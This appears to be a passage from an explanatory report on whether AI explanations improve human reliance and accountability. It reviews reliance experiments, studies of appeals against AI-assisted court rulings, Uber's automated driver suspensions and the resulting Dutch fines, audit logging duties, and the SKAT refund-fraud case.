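People showed some discernment, relying on the AI more often when it was right than when it was wrong. They did this best when they saw only the prediction. Explanations increased reliance, but much of the increase was on wrong predictions, and accuracy didn't meaningfully change. The analysis of right and wrong predictions was exploratory and needs repeating, but its results match what Bansal and colleagues found with older systems.

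*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports that explanations in ordinary language slightly raised appropriate reliance on advice based on several kinds of data. The increase was 2.1 percentage points when people received one combined recommendation and 3.8 points when they received a separate one for each kind of data.

The paper warns against reading this as evidence that explanations helped people tell right advice from wrong. The explanations' effect on how often people followed the advice didn't differ measurably between right and wrong advice (p = 0.387). A general increase in acceptance can raise appropriate reliance if the advice is usually right, as the formula above shows. However, the explanations didn't measurably reduce how often people correctly overrode the AI, while splitting the advice by type of data did.

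For a bank, 2 to 4 better decisions in every hundred would be worthwhile if explanations cost little. But the gain would disappear if the system began to make more mistakes, because the explanations would have made the officer more willing to accept its advice but no better at spotting errors.

### When explanations help

People can learn when to trust an adviser if they find out whether the advice was right. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy*, argue that most experiments gave participants no chance to learn this way. They re-examined the 74 papers behind Vaccaro and colleagues' results. In the typical study, participants had one session of about 30 cases, with no practice and no feedback on the correct answers. Only 10 of the papers included conditions with such feedback.

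In studies that gave explanations without feedback, people working with AI clearly did worse than the better of people alone or AI alone (g = −0.31, 95 per cent interval −0.48 to −0.11). In studies that gave both explanations and feedback, people working with AI tended to do better than that benchmark (g = 0.30, −0.18 to 0.48). The estimated difference between these two groups of studies was 0.60 (0 to 0.94). In studies without explanations, feedback made no clear difference.

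This is a plausible account of why explanations so often fail. If an officer sees fifty cases in which "savings −3" went with a correct refusal and five in which it didn't, they can start to learn what the exceptions have in common. An officer who never sees outcomes can judge an explanation only by whether it seems sensible.

The evidence on feedback is weak. The favourable estimate rests on 24 results, and its interval includes zero. None of the studies randomly assigned participants to receive feedback or not, so the studies that offered it may have differed from the rest in other ways. Berger and colleagues call their findings tentative and ask for experiments that vary feedback directly.

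Explanations may be more useful in some jobs than in others, depending on how soon people can find out whether a decision was right. A fraud analyst can phone the cardholder and learn within minutes whether a payment was genuine. A doctor may get a confirmed diagnosis after a few days. A loan officer waits years to learn whether an approved loan was repaid, and never learns whether a refused applicant would have repaid.

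Explanations also help when they make advice easy to check. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2023), Vasconcelos and colleagues ran five experiments with 731 participants, who solved mazes with help from a simulated AI. When the maze was hard and the explanation made the AI's answer easy to verify, people accepted fewer wrong answers. They had little reason to check explanations that took as much effort to verify as the maze took to solve. People also checked more carefully when they could earn more by being right.

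Parts of a decision about a loan or a patient can be as easy to verify as a path through a maze, though the whole decision rarely is. A loan officer can check "savings of €10,000" against a bank statement in seconds, but has nothing to check the number −3 against. Neither explanation helps the officer judge whether savings should count double.

An explanation can also describe the system's weaknesses instead of its reasons for a particular output. Berger and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment by Tobias Rieger and others in which this improved people's performance with AI in a dynamic control task. People can learn from such an explanation which cases to check. The plain warning about patients over 80 would have been an example, although someone has to discover a weakness before anyone can warn about it.

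### Deciding first

Making people commit to their own answer before they see advice can stop them from accepting it too easily. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested this and two similar designs with 199 participants, who had to choose ingredients that would lower the carbohydrates in a meal. Participants accepted wrong advice less often with these designs than with ordinary explanations, but they gave the worst ratings to the designs that worked best. A company that chose its interface by asking users what they liked or trusted would probably have rejected those designs.

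People who decide before seeing an AI's advice don't necessarily use that advice well. In an experiment in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), participants answered difficult questions, then saw the AI's answer and finally an explanation. Their accuracy was 37.0 per cent at first, 49.8 per cent after the AI's answer, and 48.8 per cent after the explanation. Their confidence rose, although the explanation hadn't made them more accurate.

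The researchers had told participants that the AI was right about 76 per cent of the time. Someone who always copied its answer could therefore have expected to do far better than the participants did. The participants relied on the AI too little, and the explanations didn't correct this.

People may have been reluctant to give up an answer they had committed to, but the experiment can't show this because everyone answered before seeing the advice. It was also small. Its test statistics imply about 27 participants. Still, it suggests that making people decide first is better suited to tasks they do well, such as the bird identification above, than to tasks on which the system is much more accurate.

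### Time pressure and the moment of explanation

All these designs take time, and some operators have very little. In *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (2024), Swaroop and colleagues had people solve logic puzzles with different kinds of AI help. Time pressure changed which kinds were most useful. People who tended to accept too much advice also used the help differently from everyone else, so a single design may not suit a whole emergency department. Logic puzzles are very different from emergency medicine, so the study mainly shows that findings from unhurried experiments may not hold under time pressure.

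A person may also not have time to read an explanation that the system produces instantly. Adults read roughly four words a second, so a 40-word explanation takes about ten seconds to read, which is all the time allowed for an instant bank transfer.

Response times give some indication of whether people read explanations. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, response times differed between conditions mainly because people took much longer with the extremely persuasive explanations. They may have skimmed the others, or read them and spent less time thinking about the case themselves. Timing alone can't distinguish these two possibilities, but researchers could do so by tracking participants' eyes, or by putting an obvious error in the explanation and asking about it afterwards.

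In *Look Who's Talking Now* (2019), Du and colleagues put 32 people in a simulator of an automated car and gave them an explanation before the car acted, an explanation afterwards, no explanation, or an explanation with the chance to approve the action. People trusted and preferred the car more when they got the explanation before it acted. Their anxiety and mental workload didn't differ across conditions.

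The experiment measured passengers' attitudes, so it doesn't show that they became better at deciding when to take control. Early explanations are also possible only for planned actions, such as changing lanes, not for emergency braking.

A later explanation can be more useful even when an immediate one is possible. During an intensive-care alert, a nurse needs to know what to check, such as a loose sensor, and doesn't need a list of how much each input contributed to the alert. At the end of the shift, the team could compare each alert and its explanation with what actually happened to the patient. This would provide the feedback that Berger and colleagues think people need to learn from explanations. It would come too late to help a patient whose alert was wrong that morning, so staff would still need a quick way to recognise false alarms.

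The loan officer has time to do both. The bank could ask for a provisional decision, then show the score and the explanation, and require a written reason if the officer changes their mind. The experiments above can't establish whether this would improve lending, since none of them studied loan officers at work.

### Do causal explanations work better?

Miller found that people generally prefer causal reasons to statistical ones. This doesn't show that causal reasons lead to better decisions, and there is little evidence on whether they do. *AI Knows Best?* (2025), a paper on using AI to judge the quality of tutoring, cites an experiment in which causal explanations helped people recognise that an AI was wrong and so reduced blind reliance on it.

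The same work found that misleading visual cues were often more persuasive than errors in text, and that a wrong picture and wrong text together could doubly mislead people. When picture and text conflicted, people were more likely to question the AI. This suggests that an inconsistent explanation may sometimes protect people better than a polished one, because it gives them a reason to stop and think.

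None of this research compares a causal explanation with a correlational one while keeping everything else equal. In the loan example, researchers could tell one group of officers, "Each extra €10,000 of savings adds 2 points", and another, "Applicants with low savings usually get low scores." The two messages are similar in length and equally true. They could then ask both groups what score our applicant would get after receiving a gift of €10,000. Only the first group would have enough information to work out the answer, which is 8.

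That test would be about what causes the model's output. Testing whether people benefit from knowing causes in the world would be harder, because the right answer would depend on whether saving more makes a borrower less likely to default. Researchers could use a simulated world with known causes, as they do when they test recourse, but participants would then be judging simulated borrowers, which makes it harder to draw conclusions about real ones.

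### People who receive an unfavourable decision

In 2026, researchers in Dublin studied how explanations influence whether people contest a decision that affects them. According to a UCD Smurfit School press release, *People trust unfavourable AI-assisted court decisions*, 859 UK adults imagined that a court had ruled against them with the help of AI. Some got no explanation, some were told how the AI worked, and some were told how it had reached its recommendation.

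| Average on a seven-point scale | No explanation | With an explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence that the process was reliable | 2.82 | 4.22 |
| Emotional trust in the process | 2.72 | 3.60 |
| Intention to appeal | 5.26 | 4.46 (how the AI worked) or 4.33 (how it reached its recommendation) |

The press release describes the changes as significant but gives no intervals. A fall of 0.8 to 0.9 points is considerable on this scale. Even so, both groups that got explanations leaned towards appealing on average, with scores above the midpoint of 4.

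General information about how the AI worked reduced people's intention to appeal almost as much as information about their own case, although only information about their case could help them find a mistake in the decision. Feeling respected accounted for 61 to 72 per cent of the link between explanations and trust. Both results suggest that people responded largely to the court giving any explanation at all. If so, a vague or even incorrect explanation might have a similar effect. Researchers could test this by giving some participants an explanation with no real content.

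Courts may welcome fewer appeals, but the people affected by the decisions benefit only if the appeals they drop would have failed. The reported figures don't show whether explanations discourage weak appeals more than strong ones. Fewer appeals also mean fewer chances to discover errors, which matters for accountability.

The participants only imagined these situations. A real litigant has money or freedom at stake, and often a lawyer who will read the explanation for grounds of appeal. A good explanation could lead to more appeals if it reveals a mistake.

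Research that involved real defendants but no AI gives some support to the Dublin result. *The Importance of Perceived Procedural Justice Among Defendants With a Non-Western Background*, a study of Dutch criminal cases, found that defendants who felt fairly treated had weaker intentions to protest against the verdict. It notes that intending to protest isn't the same as appealing, although the two are probably related. The finding is also a correlation, which could arise because defendants who expect a harsh sentence both feel badly treated and want to appeal.

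The Dublin comparison was between AI with and without an explanation, so it doesn't show how an explained AI decision compares with a human one. *Public Perceptions of Judges' Use of AI Tools in Courtroom Decision-Making* found that people rated judges who relied on their own expertise as fairer and more legitimate than judges who used AI. Black participants gave higher ratings than white and Hispanic participants. An interpretation offered in the paper is that this may reflect a hope that AI could limit judges' discretion.

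The US National Center for State Courts (NCSC, 2023) describes an experiment in which people judged the fairness of decisions made by a human or an algorithm, with or without a hearing, and with reasoning that was easy or hard to understand. In the first scenarios, a person lost a claim for a camera refund, was denied bail or received the maximum sentence for manslaughter. People saw the human process as fairer overall, but understandable reasoning narrowed the gap. Their preference for humans seemed to come more from beliefs about accuracy and thoroughness than from a wish to have their say.

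How much people value explanations depends on the setting. *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making* reports on two citizens' juries, in which members of the public discussed cases where a more accurate system was harder to explain. The jurors thought the more accurate system was fairer for stroke care, kidney transplants and recruitment, but they preferred the explainable one for criminal justice. They were comfortable with less explainable decisions about transplants, but still expected a doctor to tell the patient about the decision and answer questions.

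The jurors were choosing rules for society, and could weigh an explanation for one patient against better treatment for many. Someone who has just lost a place on a transplant list may weigh the two differently. Their views bear on different questions, so a hospital that consulted only the public would miss what its patients need to be told.

### Whom the studies study

Healthcare has some of the strongest reasons to test explanations on the people who will use them. *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (Donoso-Guzmán, Kacafírková and colleagues, 2025) analysed 82 studies that ran such tests, based on a search in May 2024. The participants were generally suitable, since 75 of the studies included people with medical training and 56 included people with practical experience, such as oncologists.

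However, the review had already excluded weaker studies. In 18 of these, participants had no relevant knowledge, such as people without medical training judging breast cancer predictions. In another 19, a person pretended to be the AI. Medical training is also a broad category that includes students, who may need different explanations from experienced consultants.

Patients rarely took part in these studies. Only eight drew on personal experience of the condition or a connection to it, and only three examined how people who had experienced the condition used the explanations. The evidence on healthcare explanations is therefore mostly about operators rather than affected people.

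The studies were also small, with 34.5 participants on average. Among the purely quantitative ones, 21 (about half) had 16 or fewer, and only six of those acknowledged this as a limitation. A study that splits 16 people into two groups of eight is likely to detect a difference only if it is very large, about 1.5 standard deviations. Reliably detecting a difference of 0.2 standard deviations would take nearly 800 people. Many small studies that found no effect could therefore have missed a useful one, and those that did find an effect are likely to have overestimated it.

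Studies can recruit real clinicians without testing real decisions. Most of the systems were meant to support decisions (50 of the 82 studies), but Donoso-Guzmán and colleagues conclude that researchers haven't sufficiently tested the practical value of explanations in real-world settings. Jabbour's trial had far more participants than most of these studies, but it too used written cases.

A hospital that already uses AI alerts could run a more realistic trial by randomly showing explanations with some alerts and not others, then comparing the clinicians' decisions with the final diagnoses. The trial would need many alerts, because if the system is wrong 5 per cent of the time, 200 alerts contain only about ten errors that an explanation could help clinicians catch. A bank can get enough errors more easily by mixing test files with known mistakes into its officers' ordinary work and counting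 how many they catch.

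## Whether explanations make anyone accountable

Accountability has three steps. Someone has to give reasons for a decision, someone else can examine those reasons, and whoever made the decision can face consequences. The fictional bank takes the first step when it tells the applicant that savings lowered the score by 3 points. The second step requires someone who can check whether savings were 1 and whether the bank doubled them. The third requires someone who can make the bank reconsider, pay or stop.

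An explanation supplies much of the first step and some material for the second. It can't supply the third, a consequence, because imposing one requires authority over the organisation. Uber's automated suspensions of drivers in Europe went through all three steps over about six years, in an unusual order.

### What Uber told its drivers

A driver whose account Uber deactivates can no longer get work through its app. Four drivers who lost their accounts over alleged fraud sued the company in Amsterdam. According to *Uber judgment*, an account of the appeal by the law firm BDK Advokati, three of the messages Uber sent them gave no details of the alleged fraud, while the other described the behaviour that led to the deactivation. Uber told all four drivers that the decision was final.

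Uber told the court that people had made these decisions. Its software applied dozens of rules to detect possible fraud, and two members of a risk team then had to consider other facts before confirming it. In theory, those two people could have reversed each decision.

The Amsterdam Court of Appeal rejected this defence for three of the drivers in April 2023, overturning a lower court. It found that the reviews were not "much more than a purely symbolic act", as quoted by Fountain Court, a London barristers' chambers. According to WageIndicator's *April 2023*, a summary of the litigation, the court had no example of the risk team in Kraków contacting a driver after a temporary block and deciding the case on the basis of that conversation. The court accepted that a person had probably taken part in the decision about the driver who had received the detailed message, because that driver had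 also had a personal interview before losing the account.

The court held that Uber owed the other three an explanation. According to *Leg het me nog één keer uit* (Metikoš, 2023), a legal scholar's note on the rulings, the explanation had to include the factors considered and their weight "at an aggregated level". Uber had argued that the information would reveal trade secrets and help people evade its fraud checks, but the court said this could not justify withholding everything.

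The driver who had been interviewed lost the claim for further information because the court applied the right only to fully automated decisions. Metikoš objects that software can play a crucial part in a decision that a person formally makes. This is a good objection, since an interviewer may repeat what the software reported. The Court of Justice's later *SCHUFA* ruling reduces the problem when the person relies heavily on a score.

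In October 2023, a district court found that Uber still hadn't given two of the drivers an adequate explanation. It ordered the company to pay €584,000, plus €4,000 for each further day of non-compliance, according to *Uber ordered to pay €584,000 in penalties for failure to comply*, a statement by ADCU, the drivers' union that brought the case with a campaign group. Silicon Republic's *Uber fined for failing to explain AI firing of drivers* reports that the court was satisfied with the explanation given to a third driver. The penalty was for withholding an explanation and did not settle whether the two drivers had committed fraud.

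Other drivers had won a court order against Uber without getting an explanation. *Amsterdam Court orders reinstatement of Uber drivers dismissed by algorithm* (UK Human Rights Blog, 2021) reports that Uber dismissed them with no further explanation and no appeal, and that the court ordered Uber to reinstate them. The court gave a default judgment in Uber's absence, so nobody tested Uber's side of the story.

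### What the regulator penalised

The French data protection regulator received a complaint about Uber in 2020 on behalf of more than 170 drivers, according to CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026). The complaint went to the Dutch regulator because Uber has its European headquarters in the Netherlands. In August 2026, the Dutch regulator fined Uber €824,990,000.

The European Data Protection Board's official summary, *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, lists two breaches of the GDPR. Uber made fully automated decisions that Article 22 prohibits, and it told drivers too little about automated decision-making, breaching Article 13. Its systems temporarily suspended accounts over suspected fraud or low customer ratings, and permanently closed accounts when ratings stayed low.

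Uber's fraud checks screened for drivers who took unnecessary detours or accepted trips they didn't intend to complete, Sterling reports in Reuters' *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*. Uber told Reuters that the resulting suspensions were usually brief and that it had never automated permanent deactivation. It also called the fine disproportionate, partly because only 126 drivers in Europe had lost their accounts over low ratings in 2021. Uber says it ended the fraud suspensions in 2021 and the rating-based deactivations in 2022, according to Nairametrics' *Uber hit with $966 million fine over automated driver suspensions* (2026).

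| Date | Who decided | What Uber had done | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | Amsterdam district court | Dismissed drivers by automated decision | Order to reinstate them |
| April 2023 | Amsterdam Court of Appeal | Deactivated three drivers automatically and refused them information | Order to explain |
| October 2023 | Amsterdam district court | Failed to explain to two of them | €584,000, plus €4,000 a day |
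| December 2023 | Dutch regulator | Gave drivers guidance only in English, among other failures | €10 million |
| August 2026 | Dutch regulator | Decided without a person and told drivers too little | €824,990,000 |

A better message to each suspended driver would not have fixed either breach. Under Article 22, the regulator objected that no person had assessed the cases, and Article 13 concerns general information, not the reasons for an individual suspension. PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* notes that the published summary doesn't divide the fine between the two breaches, so it is unclear how much of the fine is for poor information.

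It is also uncertain whether the fine will stand. Uber has appealed, and a November note from the law firm Mills & Reeve, *€825m Fine For Uber Shines Spotlight On Automated Decision Making* (2026), reports no outcome. PPC Land cites a May 2026 analysis that found courts had annulled, or companies were challenging, close to 40 per cent of the €7.1 billion in GDPR fines announced so far. Even if the fine stands, it won't compensate the drivers. Sterling reports that PersonalData.io, a Swiss digital-rights group, is preparing a class action to seek compensation for them.

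### What an examiner needs

To check the bank, an auditor needs the application as it stood on the day of the decision, the version of the formula in use, the threshold, and the averages the bank used for comparison, as well as the letter to the applicant. With these, the auditor can rerun the decision and get a score of 6 and contributions of −1 and −3.

Suppose the bank kept the formula but has since overwritten the applicant's savings of 1 with a newer balance of 1.5. Rerunning the decision now gives 4 + 2 × 1.5 = 7, and the auditor can't tell whether the bank made a mistake or the applicant saved some money. If the bank kept only the letter, the auditor can't rerun the decision at all.

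Other people's records also matter. If another applicant with the same income and savings got a loan in the same week, the bank didn't apply its rule consistently, and the rejected applicant's letter would not reveal this.

Rerunning a decision is harder when the output varies by chance, as it often does with language models. The auditor then has to repeat the decision many times and report how often the refusal recurs. A bank that rents its model from a supplier may be unable to rerun a decision once the supplier withdraws the version that made it.

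The organisation under examination usually keeps the log, so the examiner also has to know that nobody has altered it. Abolfadl's system for detecting money laundering, in which each entry depends on the one before, is one way to provide this. A common method gives every entry a short code,

hₙ = H(hₙ₋₁, entryₙ),

where H is a function whose output changes unpredictably if anything in its input changes. Altering entry 50 changes every later code. But a bank that controls the whole log could recompute all of them, so it should regularly deposit the latest code with an outsider. Even then, the log can't reveal a decision that the bank never entered.

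To review a driver's suspension, the examiner would need the recorded route, the route the software classed as normal, the traffic at the time and the rule that triggered the suspicion. A record of the human review should show what the reviewer saw and whether they changed anything. National Law Review advises companies to document both the automated process and the review. Uber couldn't satisfy the Court of Appeal about what its reviewers had done.

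Zwenneblog (2023), a set of Dutch lecture slides, asks whether the appeal ruling partly reversed the burden of proof. Under Dutch civil procedure, whoever makes a claim normally has to prove it, but the GDPR requires an organisation to show that it complied. The GDPR rule is much fairer to drivers, who have no access to Uber's records.

The AI Act will require some of these records. Article 12 requires high-risk systems to be able to log events automatically. Developers and users must keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless another law provides otherwise. According to National Law Review, systems used to evaluate or discipline workers may count as high-risk, and the duties for such systems start on 2 December 2027.

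Logs kept under these duties may not be enough to rerun a decision. Under Article 12, logs should help identify risks and monitor the system, but the article lists minimum contents only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. For other systems, a log could record that the software ran at 14:03 without keeping all the inputs. The six-month minimum for keeping logs is also short. The French drivers complained in 2020 about events dating back to 2018, and the regulator ruled in 2026, so a company that kept its logs for only six months would have deleted most of the evidence before anyone examined it.

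The EU has a more specific rule for cars. Since July 2024, all new cars must have an event data recorder, which stores data such as speed, braking and the state of the safety systems for a few seconds around a collision. In the earlier example of the car that hit a pedestrian, the recorder should show whether emergency braking activated. But it doesn't have to store camera images, so investigators might still not know whether the camera missed the pedestrian, which they would need to know to work out the actual cause.

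The EU regulation on recorders also requires the data to be anonymous, and provides for authorities to use it only for accident research and analysis. Whether a court can use it to assign blame depends on other law. Cars approved under United Nations rules to drive themselves must also record when the automated system was on and when it asked the driver to take over. These records help establish who was supposed to be driving, which is often the first thing a court needs to know.

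### When the organisation can't prove what its system relied on

An organisation may need such evidence to hold other people accountable. *Ctrl+Alt+Deceit* (2026), by the law firm Dechert, describes how the Danish tax authority, SKAT, lost a fraud claim of about £1.4 billion in an English court. SKAT had paid 4,170 claims for dividend tax refunds between August 2012 and July 2015, and later sued, alleging that false statements in those claims had induced it to pay.

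To win, SKAT had to prove that it had relied on those statements. The employee who processed the claims didn't have to analyse them, so the court found no human reliance. Under English law, a computer system can rely on a statement if its designers built it on the assumption that whoever supplies the information is telling the truth. But SKAT produced no evidence that anyone had designed its system this way. The system paid whenever a claim arrived in the correct form. The court called SKAT's controls "so flimsy as to be almost non-existent" and found that they had caused the payments.

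The software was simple, and "the form was complete" would have been a faithful explanation of every payment. That explanation also defeated the claim, because SKAT lacked proof that the truth of the statements had affected the system's decisions.

Suppose someone with an income of 4 gets a loan from the fictional bank by reporting savings of 3 when they have 1. If the bank reruns the application with the true figure, the score falls from 10 to 6, which shows that the lie changed the decision. Design documents could show that the bank expected truthful figures. If the bank's program had approved every completed form, both runs would have ended in approval.

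Dechert concludes that an inadequate system "will be fatal" to a claim of this kind. That seems too strong, because the owner of a poor system might still be able to prove that the system relied on a statement. The Court of Appeal is due to hear SKAT's case in March 2027 and may take a different view.

### Whether a right to reasons helps

Defenders of individual explanations argue that people can't contest a decision without knowing its grounds. Metikoš cites several scholars and European regulators who take this view. A driver accused of making a detour can produce evidence that the road was closed, but only if Uber identifies the trip instead of just alleging "fraudulent activities."

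Individual requests can also lead to wider enforcement. Sterling reports that PersonalData.io helped the French drivers seek data about the algorithmic decisions that affected them, and that this eventually led to the Dutch investigation.

Critics reply that the right to an explanation leaves too much work to the affected person. Lilian Edwards and Michael Veale argued in *Slave to the Algorithm?* (2017), which Metikoš cites, that most people lack the time, money and expertise to use it. The Amsterdam drivers had the support of a union and a campaign group but still needed an appeal and a further lawsuit to get an explanation, and people who have just lost their income can rarely wait that long.

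Another worry is that explanations pacify people. The title of *A Procedural Sedative* (2025), an article on the GDPR right, expresses this worry, although its abstract also calls the right one of the most important remedies for contesting AI. In the Dublin study of imagined court rulings, even general information about the AI made people less inclined to appeal, which gives the worry some support.

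The organisation that made the decision also writes the explanation, and it can make the decision look harmless by choosing what to include or leave out. The affected person usually can't detect this, but an examiner with the inputs and the model often can, which is a reason to give the records to someone other than the affected person.

The critics are right that individual explanations shouldn't be the main safeguard. But the Uber case is a poor argument for abolishing them, because the investigation began with complaints from people who wanted to know what had happened to them.

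### Audits, statistics, human review and liability

Outcome statistics can reveal patterns that no individual explanation contains. Suppose a platform has 10,000 drivers in each of two groups, and suspends 200 in the first and 400 in the second. It could send all 600 a true explanation, such as "your rating fell below 4.6", and none of them would learn from it that the second group's suspension rate was twice as high.

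The difference in suspensions between the two groups doesn't by itself show unfairness, because the groups might behave differently. The evidence would be much stronger if careful reviews found that 10 per cent of suspensions in the first group and 30 per cent in the second were wrong, meaning the platform had wrongly suspended 20 drivers in the first group and 120 in the second. Such evidence depends on the quality of the reviews and on data about group membership, which organisations often don't collect for traits such as ethnicity.

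An audit can combine these statistics with reruns of individual decisions. It spares affected people the work, but someone has to make sure it happens. Since 2023, New York City has required employers to publish bias audits of certain automated hiring tools. Lucas Wright and colleagues checked 391 employers in their study *Null Compliance* (2024) and found audits from only 18. Some of the others may not have used such tools, but outsiders can't tell because employers largely decide for themselves whether the law covers them.

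Human review can give one person a quick correction, which statistics and audits do not. PPC Land reports that the Dutch regulator's draft guidance of March 2025 requires reviewers to have real authority to overrule the system, and to use it when necessary. Reviewers need an explanation too, but the experiments in the previous section suggest that they may accept wrong advice even when they have one. An organisation should therefore record how often its reviewers overrule the system.

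Uber's point that few drivers lost their accounts over ratings partly weakens its case, because a small number of deactivations is easier for people to review. At two hours per case, reviewing 126 deactivations would take one person 252 hours, or a little over six weeks of work. Suspected fraud is different, because a platform may have to act before a person can review the case. It could suspend the account at once and have a person review it within hours, but the suspension is fully reversible only if the platform repays the income lost by drivers it later clears.

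The regulator was stricter and said that a human being should have looked at these decisions first, in a statement quoted in *Dutch Data Protection Authority Fines Uber €825 Million for Fully Automated Deactivation* (Ravia and Hammer, 2026). The Digital Omnibus proposals are more permissive. PPC Land reports that they would let organisations rely on automation alone in permitted cases, even where a person could have made the decision.

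Liability can work without any explanation of the software. Suppose the law made a platform pay €150 for each day of an unjustified suspension. If 5 per cent of 1,000 one-day suspensions were unjustified, the platform would owe 50 × €150 = €7,500. It would then have a reason to reduce its errors even if no court understood its model. A court would still have to establish whether the driver had a good reason for the detour, but it could do that from the facts of the trip, without an explanation of the model.

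The EU's new product liability rules apply to products put on the market from 9 December 2026. They cover software, don't require proof of negligence, and let courts presume a defect if the manufacturer fails to disclose evidence as ordered. They could help a pedestrian injured by a driverless car. They don't cover purely financial losses, so a suspended driver or someone refused a loan would have to rely on other law.

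Liability of this kind is least useful for the loan applicant. Investigators can often find out whether a driver committed fraud or a car hit someone, but nobody can observe whether a refused applicant would have repaid, so a court has no outcome to compare the refusal with. The court can only check whether the bank used correct data, applied a lawful rule and treated similar applicants alike, and it needs an explanation and the records behind it to do so.
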